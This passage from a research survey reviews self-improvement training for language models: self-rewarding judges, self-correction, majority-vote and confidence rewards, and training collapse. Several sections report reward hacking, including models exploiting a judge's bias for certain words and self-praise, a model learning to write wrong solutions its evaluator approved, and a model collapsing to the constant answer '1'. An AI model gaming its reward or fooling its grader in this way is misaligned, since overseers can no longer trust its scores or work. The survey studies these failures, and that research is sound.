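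The most convincing evidence that training has taught a model something new would come from problems outside the training set, with fresh attempts by the original model and a check of the reasoning. Testing the individual skills before training, as Qu proposes, would also help. If the model had all the skills but almost never combined them, success after training would show that it had learned a new combination. If pass@1 rises but pass@k at large $k$ hardly changes, training has probably made the model more reliable at producing solutions it could already find.

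By this standard, ordinary RLVR runs have mostly improved reliability. Controlled tasks provide good evidence that reinforcement learning can also teach new combinations, but the evidence from general mathematics is more limited. Both effects can occur in the same run, so overall pass@k can't settle the dispute.

The original model's coverage also limits improvement less over many rounds than a single round suggests. In STaR's addition experiment, success on short sums made longer ones learnable, and the model went from near-zero accuracy to solving most of them. Nobody measured how often the original GPT-J would have solved the longer sums in thousands of attempts, so this evidence is only suggestive. It does show how a model can build on rare successes from one round in the next.

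### How much the answer key contributes

Yue and colleagues' figures allow a rough estimate of the gap with a perfect verifier. If the model samples 256 answers to a problem and at least one is right, filtering with the answer key leaves only right answers. If none is right, we assume filtering changes nothing. The gap is then about pass@256 minus pass@1. On the held-out problems, it was 59 points before training and still 36 points after 450 steps, when accuracy on those problems had almost stopped rising.

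The large gap on the training problems drove improvement, and accuracy on them was still rising, but those gains carried over less and less to new problems. Held-out accuracy can therefore level off long before the gap closes, even with a nearly perfect verifier.

On CommonsenseQA, both the answer key and the model's reasoning contributed to STaR's accuracy of 72.5%. Training on the key alone gave 60.0%, and prompting for reasoning alone gave 36.6%. Each answer is a choice among five options, which takes at most 2.3 bits, so the answers to all 9,741 training questions fit in less than 3 kilobytes. The model wrote almost all of the text it learned from, but STaR used the key to select which rationales to keep.

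None of this shows that a model could make that selection itself. When Song and colleagues had a 7B Qwen-1.5 model grade its own answers to school mathematics problems, the gap was about 7 points. A perfect answer key could have produced a gap of up to 47 points on the same answers.

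## Training experiments in which the model grades its own work

Without an answer key, a training program can have a language model grade each answer and then train on the grades. Training can still work when the grades are often wrong, as long as good answers get higher grades on average and this remains true as training changes the answers.

### Preferences written by a model

The approach started in safety training. In *Constitutional AI* (2022), Bai, Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic set out to train an assistant to decline harmful requests and explain why, without paying people to label harmful answers. Their method has two stages.

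In the first, a model trained only to be helpful answers a prompt designed to elicit something harmful. It then criticizes its answer according to one of 16 written principles and rewrites it. A pretrained model trains on the rewritten answers.

In the second stage, the new model writes two answers to each prompt. A "feedback model" receives both answers, a principle, and a multiple-choice question about which answer is less harmful. Its probabilities for options A and B become the label. Bai and colleagues combined 182,831 of these comparisons with 135,296 human comparisons of helpfulness, trained a reward model on the mixture, and used its scores for reinforcement learning.

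Crowdworkers judged the resulting assistant less harmful than one trained on human labels for harmlessness. This is better evidence than an AI judge's approval. But the comparison favored the new method, because Bai and colleagues told the crowdworkers to prefer non-evasive answers, while the older human labels had probably rewarded evasiveness.

People wrote the principles and supplied the helpfulness labels, so the model was not improving entirely on its own. Even with this human input, the method had problems that recurred in later work. When the feedback model reasoned before choosing, its probabilities were nearly always close to 0% or 100%, and training on them produced extreme answers. Bai and colleagues got better results by clamping the probabilities to between 40% and 60%. Too much training also made the assistant harsh, or led it to add stock reassurance such as "you are valid,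 valued, and cared for".

### Self-Rewarding Language Models

Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, used the same model as writer and judge, and let the judge change along with the writer. They started with Llama 2 70B and fine-tuned it on 3,200 human-written answers and 1,630 examples of grading. A model had written the grading examples, but Yuan and colleagues kept only those that ranked answers in the same order as people had. Each self-graded round then worked as follows:

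1. A separate, fixed model writes new prompts.
2. The model being trained writes four answers to each prompt.
3. The same model scores every answer three times, and the program averages the scores. The scoring prompt awards up to five points, one each for being relevant, covering much of the question, being useful, being clear and well organized, and showing expertise.
4. The highest- and lowest-scoring answers form a preference pair. The program drops the pair if they tie.
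5. The model trains on the pairs with direct preference optimization (DPO).

Yuan and colleagues report three iterations, but the first is the training on human data, so the model graded itself in only two.

| | Before self-grading | After one round | After two rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Win rate against GPT-4 Turbo, judged by GPT-4 (%) | 9.9 | 15.4 | 20.4 |
| Agreement with human rankings of pairs (%) | 78.7 | 80.4 | 81.7 |
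| Average answer length (characters) | 1,092 | 1,552 | 2,552 |
| Accuracy on school mathematics (%) | 60.3 | 59.3 | 57.7 |

The model became a better judge without any new grading examples, which Yuan and colleagues attribute to it following instructions better in general. But the earlier training on 1,630 grading examples drawn from human data had improved its judging much more. Before that training, it agreed with human rankings only 65.1% of the time.

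Rejection sampling, the simplest form of the loop, trains only on high-scoring answers, and it did not help here. The model improved only when training used pairs of high- and low-scoring answers.

Yuan and colleagues expected the improvement to level off eventually, but two rounds were too few to show it. A later team ran the method for four rounds on Llama 3 8B. The win rate rose from 26.9% after the first round to 30.4% after the second and 34.9% after the third, but only to 35.5% after the fourth.

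### Training the judging as well

That rerun was the baseline in *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (2024), which attributes the plateau to the model never being trained to judge. Its method gives the same model a third role, "meta-judge", in which it compares two of its own written judgments of an answer and picks the more accurate one. The two judgments form a preference pair that trains the model as a judge, just as pairs of answers train it as a writer.

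Four rounds of ordinary self-rewarding raised the model's win rate from 25.5% to 35.5%. Four rounds from the same starting model, with the judge also trained in the first two, raised it to 39.4%, so judge training accounted for about 4 of the 14 points gained.

Whether the judge itself improved is less clear. By the end, it agreed with GPT-4 on 64.5% of the pairs it had picked as best and worst, compared with 64.4% for the judge without this training. On pairs GPT-4 had already ranked, its agreement was higher than the untrained judge's, 57.4% against 53.0%, but there were only 170 such pairs.

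The meta-judge also deteriorated quickly. It preferred the judgment with the higher score 63% of the time in the first round and 98% in the second. When two judgments gave the same score, it picked the first one shown 48% of the time in the first round and 88% in the second. Because the same model wrote the answers, judged them and evaluated those judgments, the meta-judge had the same weaknesses as the judge. The researchers stopped training the judge after two rounds.

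### Biases that look like progress

Answer length is the best-documented problem. Language models tend to rate longer answers higher, so self-rewarding training makes a model's answers longer, which then raises its score on a benchmark judged by another language model. In Yuan and colleagues' experiment, answers more than doubled in length while the win rate doubled. They acknowledge that length may explain part of the result. They also compared answers to 50 prompts themselves, without knowing which model wrote each answer, and saw improvement in each round, though people can prefer longer answers too.

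*Meta-Rewarding Language Models* limits growth in answer length by using the shortest answer with nearly the best score as the preferred answer in training, and the longest with nearly the worst score as the rejected one. After four rounds, the baseline's raw win rate was 36.1% with no length control and 32.0% with strong control. The order reversed on a version of the benchmark that adjusts for length, where the rates were 34.7% and 35.8%.

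A judge may also prefer its own style, and the scoring prompt in this case encouraged that by giving the fourth point to answers clearly written from an AI assistant's perspective. A similar effect appears when models revise text. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,250 papers, describes a study of literary translation in which revision pulled translations towards the revising model's usual way of writing. Revision mainly improved fluency, style and terminology, with less consistent gains in how well the translations conveyed the original.

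Scores can also bunch at the top of the scale. During meta-rewarding, the judge's average score for a fixed set of answers rose from 4.1 to above 4.7 out of 5, so a rising self-assigned score is not evidence of improvement. Bunching also removes training data. If a judge gives full marks to nine answers in ten, four answers to the same prompt all tie about two thirds of the time, and the program discards them. Fractional scores such as 4.75, which the judge gave although the prompt asked for whole points, prevented some of these ties.

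Even without ties, the best and worst answers become more alike as the model improves, which weakens the training signal. *Temporal Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) addresses this by taking rejected answers from an earlier model and preferred answers from a temporary, more advanced model.

A judge's bias does the most damage when the model can discover it during training. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes judges that were deliberately given preferences for certain words, formats, tones or self-praise. Models learned to exploit the preferences for words and self-praise on both datasets. Their measured reward kept rising while the score from an unbiased judge stalled or fell. Models did not exploit the bias in two other cases, one involving tone and one involving format, perhaps because they rarely wrote that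 way by chance and so never received the reward. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) reports that self-praise was also a problem in ordinary development, and addresses it by basing part of the reward on fixed rules that praise cannot influence.

Tuning the judge's prompt can bring its grades closer to human judgments, but the improvement may not hold beyond the examples used for tuning. Yuan and colleagues found that their scoring prompt matched human rankings 65.1% of the time with an early model, compared with 26.6% for another five-point prompt. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026), one judge agreed with human labels on 80% of the 15 cases used for tuning but only 51.9% of the full set of 54.

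### How errors grow in the loop

Zhu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Mitigating the Fragility of Self-Rewarding Optimization*, tested how many wrong verdicts a self-rewarding loop tolerates. They trained Llama-3.1-8B on safety questions for three rounds, using GPT-5's verdicts as the truth. At the start, 89.9% of Llama's answers were good, and its verdicts agreed with GPT-5's 84.8% of the time. To make Llama a worse judge, they flipped some of its correct verdicts at random.

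The share of good answers rose by 2.3 points without flips and by 0.3 points when initial agreement was 80.6%. It fell by 13.3 points when initial agreement was 72.1%.

Most of that fall came from feedback between the two roles, in which bad verdicts made the model a worse judge and so led to more bad verdicts. Zhu and colleagues repeated the experiment with a judge frozen after the first round. At 72.1% agreement, the loss in later rounds was 0.1 points with the frozen judge and 12.8 points with the one that kept training.

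Neither 80% nor 85% agreement is a general minimum. Zhu and colleagues found that the threshold varies with the model and the task, and a judge that approved everything would have agreed with GPT-5 about 90% of the time here while giving the model nothing to learn from.

Freezing the judge removes this feedback, but the model can still learn to fool the judge. *RLSR* (2025) uses a frozen copy of the model to mark answers to arithmetic puzzles and integrals as correct or incorrect. The judge receives only the final answer, so the surrounding text can't affect its verdict. *Process-based Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) instead has the model judge each step of the reasoning on mathematics problems.

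A small amount of ground truth can also help. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), a model that trained on its own evaluations improved at first. With much longer training, its accuracy collapsed while its reward kept rising, because it had learned to write wrong solutions that the evaluator approved. Including true answers for 1% of the prompts prevented the collapse.

### Self-correction without outside help

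In 2023, researchers claimed that several methods let models improve an answer simply by reviewing it. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, found that some of these results depended on using the answer key to stop the review as soon as an answer was right, so the model could not change a correct answer to a wrong one.

The table shows accuracy in percent after up to two rounds of review:

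| | First answer | Review, with the key deciding when to stop | Review without help |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, school mathematics | 75.9 | 84.3 | 74.7 |
| GPT-3.5, five-choice common-sense questions | 75.8 | 89.7 | 41.8 |
| GPT-4, school mathematics | 95.5 | 97.5 | 89.0 |
| GPT-4, five-choice common-sense questions | 82.0 | 85.5 | 80.0 |

On the five-choice questions, knowing from the answer key which answers are wrong helps a great deal, even if the model then guesses. If GPT-3.5 had tried two of the four remaining options at random whenever it was wrong, its accuracy would have reached 88%.

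Huang and colleagues concluded that the models could not reliably judge their own reasoning. They also traced some earlier gains from self-correction to poor initial prompts. In one writing task, the revision prompt had given clearer instructions than the initial prompt. When those instructions were moved to the initial prompt, the initial score rose from 53.0 to 81.8, and self-correction then lowered it to 75.1.

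Revision is also a stricter test than filtering. A filter can discard a good answer and keep another to the same question, but a revision that spoils a right answer costs a point. If $a$ is initial accuracy, $r$ the share of wrong answers repaired and $h$ the share of right answers spoiled, accuracy changes by

$$\Delta=(1-a)r-ah.$$

At GPT-4's accuracy of 95.5%, changing 1% of right answers to wrong ones cancels the benefit of correcting 21% of wrong ones. A model that checks itself fairly well can therefore still lose accuracy by revising its answers, especially if its accuracy was already high.

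The formula comes from *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?* (Zhang, 2026), which tested 29 open-weight models and found more mixed results. Revision lowered accuracy in 20 of 28 cases on reading comprehension, 10 of 28 on school mathematics and 9 of 26 on causal inference. Some gains were large. Llama-3.1-8B rose from 17.4% to 43.0% on school mathematics, even though revision made 19% of its right answers wrong. Its first score is surprisingly low for easy problems, so the second attempt may partly have made up for a poor setup, as in Huang and colleagues' writing task. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, a model trained for reasoning, gained 6.5 points, and revision made only 4% of its right answers wrong.

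The blanket claim that models can't correct their own reasoning is therefore out of date. Zhang also notes that reinforcement learning can now train models to correct themselves. *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (2026) argues that whether unaided correction helps depends on the task, and Chen and colleagues observe that it works better when there are explicit requirements to check. They also find that most new systems instead base their critiques on an outside signal, such as the result of running the code.

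### A closed loop compared with true labels

Few of these experiments show how much better the model would have done with correct labels. Qi, Baby and colleagues (2026), in *On the Generalization Gap in Self-Evolving Language Model Reasoning*, made that comparison on Knights and Knaves puzzles. Everyone in a puzzle either always tells the truth or always lies, and the solver must work out from their statements who lies. Each puzzle has exactly one solution, and puzzles with more people are harder.

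The model wrote eight answers to each puzzle and judged each answer 16 times. An answer counted as good if the model judged it correct in at least a set share of those judgments, usually 60%, and as bad if it judged it incorrect in at least that share. DPO then trained the model on pairs of good and bad answers. In the comparison runs, an answer counted as good if it matched the true solution. Most runs trained only on puzzles with two or three people, and all tests used puzzles with two to eight.

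The last column divides the gain from self-grading by the gain from true labels under the same procedure.

| Model and training | Accuracy before (%) | Self-graded (%) | True labels (%) | Share of the gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B, one round | 7.8 | 8.4 | 12.5 | 13% |
| Gemma 3 4B, one round | 31.0 | 40.7 | 46.6 | 62% |
| Gemma 3 4B, one round on two to five people | 31.0 | 41.1 | 48.8 | 57% |
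| Gemma 3 4B, two or three people, then four or five | 31.0 | 44.8 | 53.3 | 62% |
| Gemma 3 12B, one round | 47.5 | 51.1 | 53.6 | 59% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, one round | 17.3 | 19.4 | 30.6 | 16% |

The two larger Gemma models got about 60% of the benefit of true labels in every like-for-like comparison. The 1B model and Qwen got much less.

Qi and colleagues describe a gap of 8 to 13 points for the 4B model, but they compare every self-graded method with the 53.3% accuracy of a two-stage curriculum that used true labels. When self-grading and true labels are compared under the same procedure, the gap is 5.9 points for one round and 8.5 for the curriculum. Repeating self-grading on the same puzzles raised accuracy to 43.3% in the second round and 44.1% in the third. Nobody ran three rounds with true labels, so the 44.1% has no direct comparison.

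True labels mattered most on the harder puzzles. When the 4B model graded itself on the easy puzzles and trained with true labels on the harder ones, it reached 53.3%, the same as with true labels throughout. When it trained with true labels on the easy puzzles and graded itself on the harder ones, it reached 48.0% at best, barely above the 46.6% from one labeled round.

The self-graded figures are somewhat optimistic because they come from the best of several cutoffs for the share of agreeing verdicts. For the 1B model, the other three cutoffs lowered accuracy to between 5.6% and 6.5%. Someone without labels would not have known which cutoff to choose.

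A test of the models as verifiers helps explain why the 1B model barely changed. Given 50 right and 50 wrong answers, it accepted 16 of the right ones and 15 of the wrong ones, so its verdicts gave almost no information about which answers were right. The 4B model accepted 26 right answers and 21 wrong ones, a small advantage that repeated voting could strengthen.

After one round of training, the 4B model accepted 31 right answers and only 9 wrong ones. By this measure it had become a much better verifier, yet the next two rounds added only 2.6 and 0.8 points. If the measurement is right, the loop slowed for some reason other than a shrinking generation–verification gap. But the sample was small, and the model had already trained on puzzles from the same set, which may have made them easier to judge.

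Limited coverage is another possible reason for the slowdown. Over three rounds, the 4B model's single-attempt accuracy rose by 13 points, while the share of puzzles it solved at least once in 32 attempts stayed between 77% and 79%. The training mostly sharpened the model, making it more reliable on puzzles it could already solve.

Gains were smaller on ordinary mathematics. After training on 20,000 examples built from reasoning questions without answer keys, the 4B model improved from 75.8% to 77.4% on 500 competition problems and did not improve on school mathematics. Qi and colleagues suspect that the model couldn't reliably judge open-ended solutions. That may be only part of the reason, since in a separate test the model judged competition solutions more accurately than puzzle solutions. The model also had fewer errors to fix in mathematics.

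### Whether closed loops always fall short

The 12B model came much closer to the accuracy achieved with true labels when it could also revise its answers. As verifier, the model explains what is wrong with an answer, then as generator it tries again, for up to four rounds. A pair enters the training data when the verdict changes from incorrect to correct. This raised accuracy to 52.8%, compared with 53.6% for true labels, a difference smaller than the variation between runs. On the hardest puzzles, with six to eight people, the self-graded model scored half a point higher than the model trained on true labels.

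Revision helped the smaller models less. The 4B model reached 42.2%, and the 1B model started and ended at 7.8%. In a sample of 100 answers from the 4B model, a single revision corrected 27 wrong answers and made 12 right answers wrong. For the 1B model, the two numbers were close to equal.

The 12B result is a counterexample to the claim that a closed loop can never match training on true labels. It doesn't show that true labels no longer help, because the self-graded model used several rounds of criticism and revision to produce better training answers, while the labeled model learned from a single round of sampling. Nobody tried revision with true labels. When both models used one round of sampling, the model trained on true labels still scored 2.5 points higher.

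The gain to match was also smaller for the 12B model, since true labels improved it by only 6.1 points in one round, compared with 15.6 for the 4B model. A curriculum with true labels raised the 4B model well above its one-round result and might do the same for the 12B model.

The result suggests that a capable model can make up for some missing labels with extra computation, as the theory of sharpening predicts. So far, the evidence comes from one model tested on one kind of puzzle.

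## Training experiments that reward agreement or confidence

A model can check its answers by majority vote, without writing a judgment of each one. It answers the same question many times, and a program treats the most common final answer as correct. *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (2022) introduced this method to get better answers from an existing model, and suggested also using it to produce training data.

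Suppose a question has two possible answers and a model picks the right one 60% of the time. The majority of five independent answers is right 68% of the time, and the majority of 101 is right about 98% of the time. Rewarding answers that match the majority will usually push the model towards the right answer. If the model picks the right answer to another question only 40% of the time, the majority of five is right 32% of the time, and the majority of 101 only 2%. Training on that majority teaches the model to give the wrong answer every time, after which no later vote on that question can correct it.

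Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish errors caused by unlucky sampling from errors that occur because the model's most likely answer is wrong. The chance of the first kind falls exponentially as the number of votes grows, but more votes only reinforce the second. Correcting a confident wrong majority generally takes outside information, because it looks the same as a confident right one.

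### Training on the vote

Huang, Gu and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models Can Self-Improve*, applied the idea to a Google model with 540 billion parameters. The model wrote several step-by-step solutions to each unlabeled question, then trained on those that reached the most common final answer. Accuracy on GSM8K school mathematics rose from 74.4% to 82.1%. The starting figure probably already came from choosing the most common of several answers. *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners* (2022) lists the same 74.4% for PaLM, a Google model of that size, when using the most common of 40 answers, and 56.9% for a single answer.

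*TTRL* (Zuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes "test-time reinforcement learning", which trains a model on test questions without their correct answers. The model writes 64 answers to each question, which count as votes, and the most common answer becomes the label. The method then trains the model on 32 of those answers, with a reward of 1 for matching the label and 0 otherwise. When the question comes up again, the updated model votes on a new label.

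Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy rose from 12.9% to 40.2% on AIME 2024, which has 30 hard competition problems, and from 46.7% to 83.4% on 500 MATH problems. Its accuracy on graduate-level science questions fell from 29.1% to 27.7%. Training on the 500 MATH problems with their true answers gave a similar curve.

If training only taught the model to repeat its original majority answers, its accuracy would match that of the original majority vote. In *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, He, Zuo and colleagues (2026) measured this limit with up to 1,024 votes per problem. The original Qwen2.5-Math-7B's vote was right 50.8% of the time, while the trained model's single answers were right 68.1% of the time. Practice on some problems may have helped with others. He, Zuo and colleagues describe the test as AIME 2024, but the scores after training match Zuo and colleagues' results on AMC,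 an easier competition. On AIME, the vote was right for 37% of problems when training began, so repeating the original majority answers would account for most of the rise to 40.2%.

### Mostly correct rewards from wrong labels

Zuo and colleagues attribute the success on AIME to what they call "lucky hits". Only 37% of the labels were right at first, but 92% of the rewards were, because a wrong answer correctly gets no reward as long as it differs from the label, even if the label is also wrong.

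This makes the reward look more informative than it is. Suppose that, out of 64 answers to a problem, ten agree on the same wrong answer, four are right and the other 50 are scattered among other wrong answers. The program correctly rejects those 50, so its reward is correct for 78% of the answers. But it rewards the ten matching wrong answers and rejects all four right ones. In the earlier notation, $t$ is 0 and $e$ is 17%, so training lowers accuracy on this problem.

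Average accuracy can still rise, because the model can lose at most 6 points on a problem like this, where it was right only 6% of the time. On a problem where the right answer wins the vote with 30% of the answers, it could gain up to 70 points. This imbalance explains the rise better than high reward accuracy does, since a program could achieve high reward accuracy on very hard problems by rejecting every answer.

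### Collapse into a single answer

In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) tested whether voting could sustain improvement over a longer run. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 16 problems at a time, with 32 answers to each, and compared it with the same model trained on true labels. The three training sets were 12,000 MATH problems, 919 older AIME problems, and DAPO, a harder set of 17,398 competition problems. They tested the models only on other problems.

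Peak accuracy from training on votes was roughly double the original model's, whichever training set was used. When training on MATH or the older AIME problems, this peak matched the one from true labels. When training on DAPO, it reached 75% of the final performance from true labels. But on DAPO, accuracy peaked after roughly 400 to 600 steps and then collapsed, while the model trained on true labels kept improving. Each step used 16 problems, so the decline began before the model had seen every problem once. Accuracy also collapsed on MATH after more than two passes through the data.

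On DAPO, the model's reward jumped just as its accuracy fell, and by step 1,200 it responded to every question with a few incoherent tokens and the final answer "1".

This can happen because the objective rewards agreement with the majority, not correctness. A model that always answers "1" always agrees with itself, so it earns the maximum reward of 1. A model that gives the right answer 80% of the time earns only 0.8, so switching to the constant answer would increase its reward. Always answering correctly would also earn the maximum, but it is much harder to learn.

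Shafayat and colleagues found three ways to avoid or delay the collapse. One was to stop training early, using true labels for 1% of DAPO to detect when performance peaked. Another was to take all the votes from the original model before training and keep those labels fixed. A model that always gives the same answer then matches few labels, and training remained stable. Performance was comparable to training with updated votes, so updating the labels may help less than Zuo and colleagues suggest.

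The third was to train only on the easiest third of DAPO, chosen either by the model's true accuracy or by how often its answers agreed. Neither version collapsed in three passes through the data, and performance reached about the level of training on all of DAPO with true labels. Average agreement quickly rose to about 90%, so the reward then did little to change the model further. A larger model, Qwen3-14B-Base, also collapsed on the full set but not on the easy third.

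### Rewarding confidence

Other methods skip the vote and reward the model for being confident while it writes. At each position $t$ in an answer of $T$ tokens, the model has a probability distribution $f_t$ over possible next tokens, and $f_t(y_t)$ is the probability of the token it chose. He and colleagues compared four such rewards with majority voting:

| Reward | Formula | What earns a high reward | Typical failure |
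|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 1 or 0 | Giving the most common answer | Slow decline |
| Self-certainty | $\frac{1}{T}\sum_t \mathrm{KL}(U\,\Vert\,f_t)$ | Next-token probabilities far from the uniform distribution $U$ | Slow decline or little gain |
| Token-level entropy | $-\frac{1}{T}\sum_t H(f_t)$ | Little uncertainty about each next token | Repetition |
| Trajectory-level entropy | $\frac{1}{T}\sum_t \log f_t(y_t)$ | Choosing likely tokens on average | Repetition |
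| Probability | $\prod_t f_t(y_t)$ | A likely answer as a whole | Very short answers |

The entropy $H$ is high when many tokens are plausible. It is 0.69 for two equally likely tokens and 0.06 when one of them has a probability of 99%.

The failures result from the formulas. Repeating a phrase improves both averages because each repetition becomes easier to predict. Multiplying probabilities instead of averaging favors short answers, as selecting by likelihood did with GPT-3.5.

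### Why these rewards sharpen the model

He and colleagues prove that majority-vote training concentrates all probability on the starting model's most common answer. As in the general theory of sharpening, the model amplifies preferences it already has. Let $p$ be the probability of the majority answer. With a penalty of strength $\beta$ for moving away from the current model, a complete update gives a new probability $p'$ with

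$$\frac{p'}{1-p'}=e^{1/\beta}\,\frac{p}{1-p}.$$

If $e^{1/\beta}$ is 3, an answer that starts at 40% rises to 67%, then 86%, then 95% over three updates. Real training steps complete only part of each update, but the limit is the same if each step makes enough progress and the majority answer never changes. In a check on four problems with 1,024 answers each, the majority answer's share rose from 7–15% to at least 98.5% in 50 steps.

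In the limit, rewarding agreement or confidence makes a single answer as accurate as a vote. This guarantees saturation, because the generation–verification gap falls to zero whether the model is right or wrong.

The theorem doesn't explain the later collapse. If the majority answer to each problem stayed the same, accuracy would level off at that of the original vote rather than fall to zero. Before the model can answer "1" to everything, its majority answer must change from right to wrong on some problems. That can happen because all problems share the same weights, so training on one changes the answers to others. The full proof also covers only majority voting. He and colleagues sketch a proof for most of the other rewards, but not for self-certainty.

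They also tested sharpening on individual problems by training a separate copy of Qwen3-1.7B-Base on each of 25 MATH problems with the trajectory-level reward. In 22 cases the model's preferred answer stayed right or stayed wrong as its confidence grew. Two answers changed from wrong to right and one from right to wrong.

### Rise and fall across methods

When trained on the DAPO dataset, Qwen3-1.7B-Base at first did as well with majority voting as with true labels, or slightly better. Then its reward kept rising while its accuracy fell, as in Shafayat and colleagues' experiment. A study by He and colleagues tested whether this collapse could be prevented by changing the sampling temperature, the number of answers, the size of each update batch or the penalty for moving away from the original model. Small update batches did the most harm, and training collapsed within 20 steps at the smallest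 size. The penalty delayed collapse by only about 40 steps. A run that combined the most stable settings still collapsed after about 1,000 steps, or four passes through the data.

Training collapsed sooner when more answers voted on each problem. Runs with 32 answers per problem collapsed within 180 steps and those with 16 within 220, while runs with eight or fewer completed the full pass without collapsing. This seems to conflict with Wang and colleagues, who found that training became steadier when they increased the number of answers from 16 to 64. But they trained on a small test set and used eight pairs of answers per problem in each update. In the other experiment, the extra answers were also used for training, which may have strengthened the push towards agreement.

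He and colleagues call the rise and fall universal, which overstates their results. Rewarding self-certainty was stable in several settings, though it brought little improvement. For DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, which had already been trained on another model's reasoning, the share of correct rewards stayed above 80% throughout training on DAPO.

### Why small datasets are safer

Limiting the number of problems prevented collapse in most tests. He et al. trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base for 600 steps on random subsets of DAPO. Runs with 32 or 128 problems remained stable, while those with 512 or more collapsed. The results for 32 and 512 problems held across three random samples of each size. Training directly on 40 AMC problems was also stable and improved accuracy on AIME as well.

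Shafayat and colleagues suggest that a model trained on a small set of problems soon settles on one answer to each. All its answers to a problem then get the same reward, so training has nothing left to reinforce. With a large set, the model's answers still disagree on some problems, so training keeps pushing it towards a simple rule such as "always answer 1". Consistent with this, the model trained on 32 problems moved only about half as far from the original model as the one trained on 512.

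Using a small dataset does not always prevent training from making a model agree on wrong answers. Wang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on the 30 problems of AIME 2025, where its votes were almost always wrong. Agreement rose towards 100%, and accuracy, which was only 0.8% to begin with, fell to zero.

*Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tests one remedy, which is to check the most popular answer with an external tool. *What If Consensus Lies?* (2026) instead gives positive labels only when agreement is strong, which can avoid weak majorities but not strong majorities that are wrong.

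### Collapse as a measurement

He et al. train a model on its own votes and record the time to collapse, which is the first step at which fewer than 1% of its rewards are correct. They propose using this time to predict how much the model would gain from ordinary reinforcement learning with true labels. Across seven models from three families, a later collapse was associated with a larger gain. The time to collapse predicted the gain better than the difference between pass@256 and pass@1 did.

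With settings chosen to speed up collapse, three models collapsed after 14 to 22 steps and four after 112 to 195. The full comparison used less than a fifth of the tokens needed to train all seven with true labels. But because the models fall into two distinct groups, the correlation may mostly reflect differences between kinds of model. In separate runs, the smaller of two Qwen3 models collapsed later than the larger, so the model that collapses later isn't necessarily the more capable one.

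The method also needs true labels to measure what share of the rewards is correct, although He and colleagues say it needs none. Only the training on votes works without them. Someone without labels would have to detect collapse another way, for example by checking whether the model gives the same answer to every question.

### Random rewards and Qwen models

Most of the largest gains above come from Qwen models, where an improvement is weak evidence that the reward was informative. Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) found in *Spurious Rewards* that even random rewards raised some Qwen models' scores. A random reward accepts right and wrong answers equally often, so it has no generation–verification gap. The improvement must have another source, such as training that brings out useful habits the model already had.

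Zuo and colleagues' results suggest that some of the improvement may have come from learning to finish answers. Before training, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B solved 26% of the easiest MATH problems but 36% of those of medium difficulty, which is odd if the score measures mathematical ability. Its answers to the easiest problems averaged 2,339 tokens, with a limit of 3,072, and many of them probably rambled or were cut off. After training, it solved 71% of these problems and used an average of 624 tokens. Finishing answers is a useful skill, but a model may not need accurate labels to learn it.

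An experiment by He and colleagues supports the same conclusion. They trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on 32 problems chosen because its vote was wrong. After 100 steps, none of the labels was right, but scores on AIME and AMC had improved. They take this as evidence that small datasets are safe, but the result would also be expected if almost any reward improved this model for a while. Neither they nor Shafayat and colleagues ran a comparison with random rewards, which would show how much of the early gain came from the votes.

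Rewarding agreement also helps model families other than Qwen. On the 500 MATH problems, Zuo and colleagues report gains of 15 points for Llama-3.1-8B and 10 for Mistral-Nemo, compared with 37 for Qwen2.5-Math-7B. But on AIME, Mistral-Nemo's score fell from 0.8% to zero.

The choice of reward also matters within the Qwen family, even if part of a Qwen model's early gain would have appeared anyway. Wang and colleagues trained five models, four of them Qwen, on six test sets. Rewarding low entropy led to collapse in 11 of the 30 combinations of model and test set, while rewarding agreement with the majority vote did so in three. For Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct, the majority-vote reward raised accuracy on MATH from 73.2% to 77.9%, while the entropy reward lowered it to 64.8%.

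### Checking the answer instead of counting votes

He and colleagues contrast these rewards with self-verification on Countdown, a puzzle that involves combining given numbers with arithmetic to reach a target. As with Sudoku, a solution is harder to find than to check. They trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base and Qwen3-4B-Base on 4,000 puzzles, using each model's judgment of its own answers as the reward. The model wrote an expression and was then asked, in a separate prompt, whether the expression used each number exactly once and reached the target.

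Both models reached much higher accuracy on new puzzles than with the trajectory-level reward, which suggests that the improvement depended on the reward used. Around step 200 the verdicts became less accurate, apparently because the model was learning to exploit its own errors as a judge, but they then recovered. The true success rate rose throughout.

The judging prompt made a large difference for the 1.7B base model, which improved with only one of the two prompts tested. A version already trained to follow instructions improved with both, from just above 60% to over 80%.

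He and colleagues classify this as an external reward, although the verdict comes from the model being trained. Unlike a reward for agreement or confidence, this verdict depends on a calculation about the particular expression, so always giving the same answer would no longer earn the maximum from a competent judge. The researchers did not compare self-verification with majority voting on Countdown, and a few lines of ordinary code could check these puzzles perfectly. The result is therefore encouraging for tasks with an explicit checking procedure, but it provides little evidence about proofs or essays, which are hard to judge.

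## Training experiments in which the model writes its own problems

A program can generate unlimited new Countdown puzzles, but most training sets are finite. Once a model solves a problem on every attempt, even a perfect verifier has no wrong answers to filter out, so the gap on that problem is zero. New problems could create a gap again if they are hard enough that the model sometimes gets them wrong, and if the verifier can still tell the wrong answers from the right ones.

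In proposer–solver training, the model writes the new problems itself. A typical round works as follows:

1. The proposer writes a batch of tasks, often after seeing earlier ones and an instruction to write something different.
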